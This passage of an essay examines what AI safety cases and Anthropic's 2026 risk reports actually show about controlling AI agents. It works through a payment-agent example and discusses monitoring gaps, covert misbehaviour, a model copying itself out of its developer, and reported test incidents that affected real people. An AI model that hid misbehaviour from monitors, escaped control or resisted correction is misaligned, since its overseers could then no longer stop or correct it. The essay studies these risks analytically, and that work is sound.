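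- The director doesn't suspend access, because the clerk who saw the warning thought it was a false alarm.
- The director suspends access halfway through a batch, and staff then pay some of the invoices twice by hand.
- The director suspends access too late, because nobody read the warning until the next morning.
- The suspension ends automatically after an hour, before anyone has found the fault.

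In the late suspension example, if software outside the agent limits unapproved payments to a total of $20,000 an hour, the company has at least two and a half hours before it loses $50,000. During the day, a warning arrives within 30 minutes, the clerk needs an hour to check it and reach the director, and the bank takes 15 minutes to cut off access. The company loses at most $35,000 in that hour and 45 minutes, so the claim holds.

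The safety case doesn't hold at night. If the fault starts at 7:30 p.m. and the warning arrives at 8 p.m., nobody may read it until 8 a.m. The bank would then cut off access at 9:15 a.m., and the company could have lost $275,000 by then. The company could forbid payments overnight, give someone on the night shift authority to suspend access, or lower the limit to about $3,600 an hour.

The evidence for this branch should include attempts to make the agent exceed the hourly limit and timed drills at different hours, some of them unannounced. The company should also confirm that suspending access cancels payments already waiting at the bank. Most of this evidence would support only the claim that the company can stop the agent. To show that it can also correct the agent, the company would need to change the agent's instructions and test whether the agent then rejects the forgeries.

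The branch depends on both kinds of control. Without the hourly limit, the agent could empty the account before anyone reached the director, and if no one could suspend its access, losses could pass $50,000 in the third hour. A forged invoice for $40,000 would need a separate branch, because its payment would depend on whether a manager noticed the forgery.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases, and their main conclusions concern harm. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of high-stakes sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether the model posed "a significant risk of autonomous actions" that would contribute to serious harm later. A finding of no significant risk would not mean that people decide each of the model's acts or could correct the model.

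The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case about misalignment through eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient. The evidence supports several different conclusions, and none of the eight claims is simply that people control the models.

| Evidence in the August report | What it mainly supports |
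|---|---|
| Tests of whether models can hide misbehaviour | Inability to misbehave unnoticed |
| Alignment assessments and experience with earlier models | Trustworthiness |
| Monitoring after the event | General control, where harm is reversible and someone can act on a warning |
| Sandboxes, blocking classifiers and reviews of code changes | Operation-level control over the acts they cover |
| Review before a model's internal deployment | General control over whether and how the company uses the model |

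The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic treats each part of the risk as a product of three factors: the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Control mostly affects the last factor. The post identifies the claim about covert capabilities as the most important, because many of the other claims rely on nobody having observed certain kinds of misbehaviour, which is weak evidence if the models can hide it. thezvi notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its claims would fail if this one were false.

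The argument about reversible harm from internal use relies more on control. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably need to make many attempts, that many of these would occur where the company monitors, that it would detect at least one, and that it would then prevent serious harm. If each of these four steps had a 90% chance of holding given the earlier ones, there would be only about a 66% chance that all four held.

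This is an argument for general control. It allows some harmful acts to succeed, as long as the company catches one and corrects the model in time. It gives little reassurance about an act that needs to succeed only once, and Anthropic treats irreversible threats separately. For those threats, Anthropic concentrates on a model copying itself out of the company or running secretly inside it, and argues that the company would probably limit the harm. thezvi is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out, or that the harm would be limited if one did. The objection is fair, because a good record of correcting recurring faults is not evidence that the company could stop a single escape.

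Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but wanted to allow for uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. It had not yet reviewed the records of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which Mythos 5 had affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published its assessment of those records ten weeks after the risk report.

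Outside reviewers with varying access have checked parts of these reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. Reviewers working this way can find a weak argument more easily than evidence that the company left out.

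According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR has had access similar to an employee's since October. Readers still can't check everything METR saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers advance faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk.

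In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because low risk is a conclusion about harm, whereas a warning threshold is a tool of general control that helps a company decide when to tighten its limits. A company that misses the crossing may lose time it needs, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

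### Four inferences with a missing premise

People's approval of an agent's acts establishes operation-level control only if every relevant act came up for approval and the approvers understood what they were approving and could refuse. Records of approval aren't enough to show this, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests. To establish general control, the company would also have to show that somebody can correct the agent.

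Being able to switch an AI system off gives a company control over the system's individual acts only if somebody sees each act before it takes effect and would use the switch to prevent the wrong ones. The switch would then work as a way of refusing approval. Most companies that claim control of a system's acts because they can switch it off probably mean something weaker, that they could prevent serious harm, and even that requires them to use the switch in time.

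If a company argues that its agent would obey because nobody has seen a violation, it needs to know that it would have seen one if one had occurred. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is disposed to break the rules. A clean record reduces that chance to about 1% if monitoring would have exposed such an agent 90% of the time, but only to about 8% if monitoring would have exposed it 20% of the time.

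A search's findings also depend on which records it covers. Anthropic at first overlooked the fourth break-in because its search of about 141,000 test records did not include the set that contained it.

Even perfect monitoring of an agent that nobody has ever told to stop would not show that it would stop if told to, because it may be obedient only "on distribution", in Carey and Everitt's sense.

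A low average risk does not by itself show that something prevents each grave act. That conclusion also requires the premise that an effective barrier covers each kind of grave act. Suppose one company's agent has a 1% chance each year of trying to send the company's $1 million to a fraudster, and nothing would stop it. Another company's agent has a 50% chance of trying, but a barrier stops 98% of attempts. Both companies have an expected loss of $10,000 a year, but only the second has anything that would prevent the act. If the first company has misjudged its agent and the true chance of an attempt is also 50%, its expected loss is $500,000 a year.

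### A reply from safety-case authors

Someone who writes safety cases could answer that these mistakes are the fault of careless readers. The author claimed that serious harm was unlikely, and people mainly want to avoid harm. If a weak model can't hurt anyone, demanding proof that somebody controls it would waste effort. A good author would also combine several arguments, so that a mistake in one need not invalidate the whole case.

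This is a good defence of the top claim, but a safety case can still be wrong, and what happens then depends on general control. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep investigating whether a safety case still holds and revoke the system's certification if it doesn't. Revoking certification protects people only if somebody can then stop or restrict the system. This applies even to a system that its developer approved because it seemed incapable of doing harm.

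According to The Next Web, Anthropic made such a correction to its February report, in which it hadn't treated the platforms that contractors used as a source of risk, although the filters against biological weapons were off there. Anthropic later raised the report's risk verdict from "very low" to "low" and concluded that it was more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about.

Another good reply is that writing a safety case makes people think. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the value to come from clearer reasoning by researchers. It also warns that people who set out to argue that a system is safe may convince themselves that it is. Clymer and colleagues suggest reviewing the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous.

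A written argument also gives outsiders something specific to criticise. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the small sample and loosely framed questions in a staff survey about using the model. An overall verdict of "very low risk" would have been much harder to criticise without the reasoning behind it.

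Authors can avoid misleading readers by stating what they tested, what they found and what remains possible. The supplier company might use wording like this, with figures from its own tests:

| Instead of | The company could write |
|---|---|
| "People approve its acts, so it is under control." | "Managers decide on every payment above $10,000. They rejected 46 of 50 forged invoices that we planted among real ones. They cannot change the agent's instructions." |
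| "We can switch it off, so we control what it does." | "In daytime drills, we suspended bank access within 1 hour 45 minutes of the first bad payment. The agent can make up to $35,000 in unapproved payments in that time." |
| "We have seen no violations, so it obeys." | "Our monitor found no violations in the quarter of actions it read. It recognised 18 of 20 that we planted there. In separate tests, the agent stopped mid-task in all 200 trials." |
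| "The risk is low, so serious fraud cannot happen." | "We expect to lose less than $5,000 a year to fraud. If a manager approves a large forged invoice, nothing else will stop the payment." |

Each statement should also give the date of the test and the version of the model.
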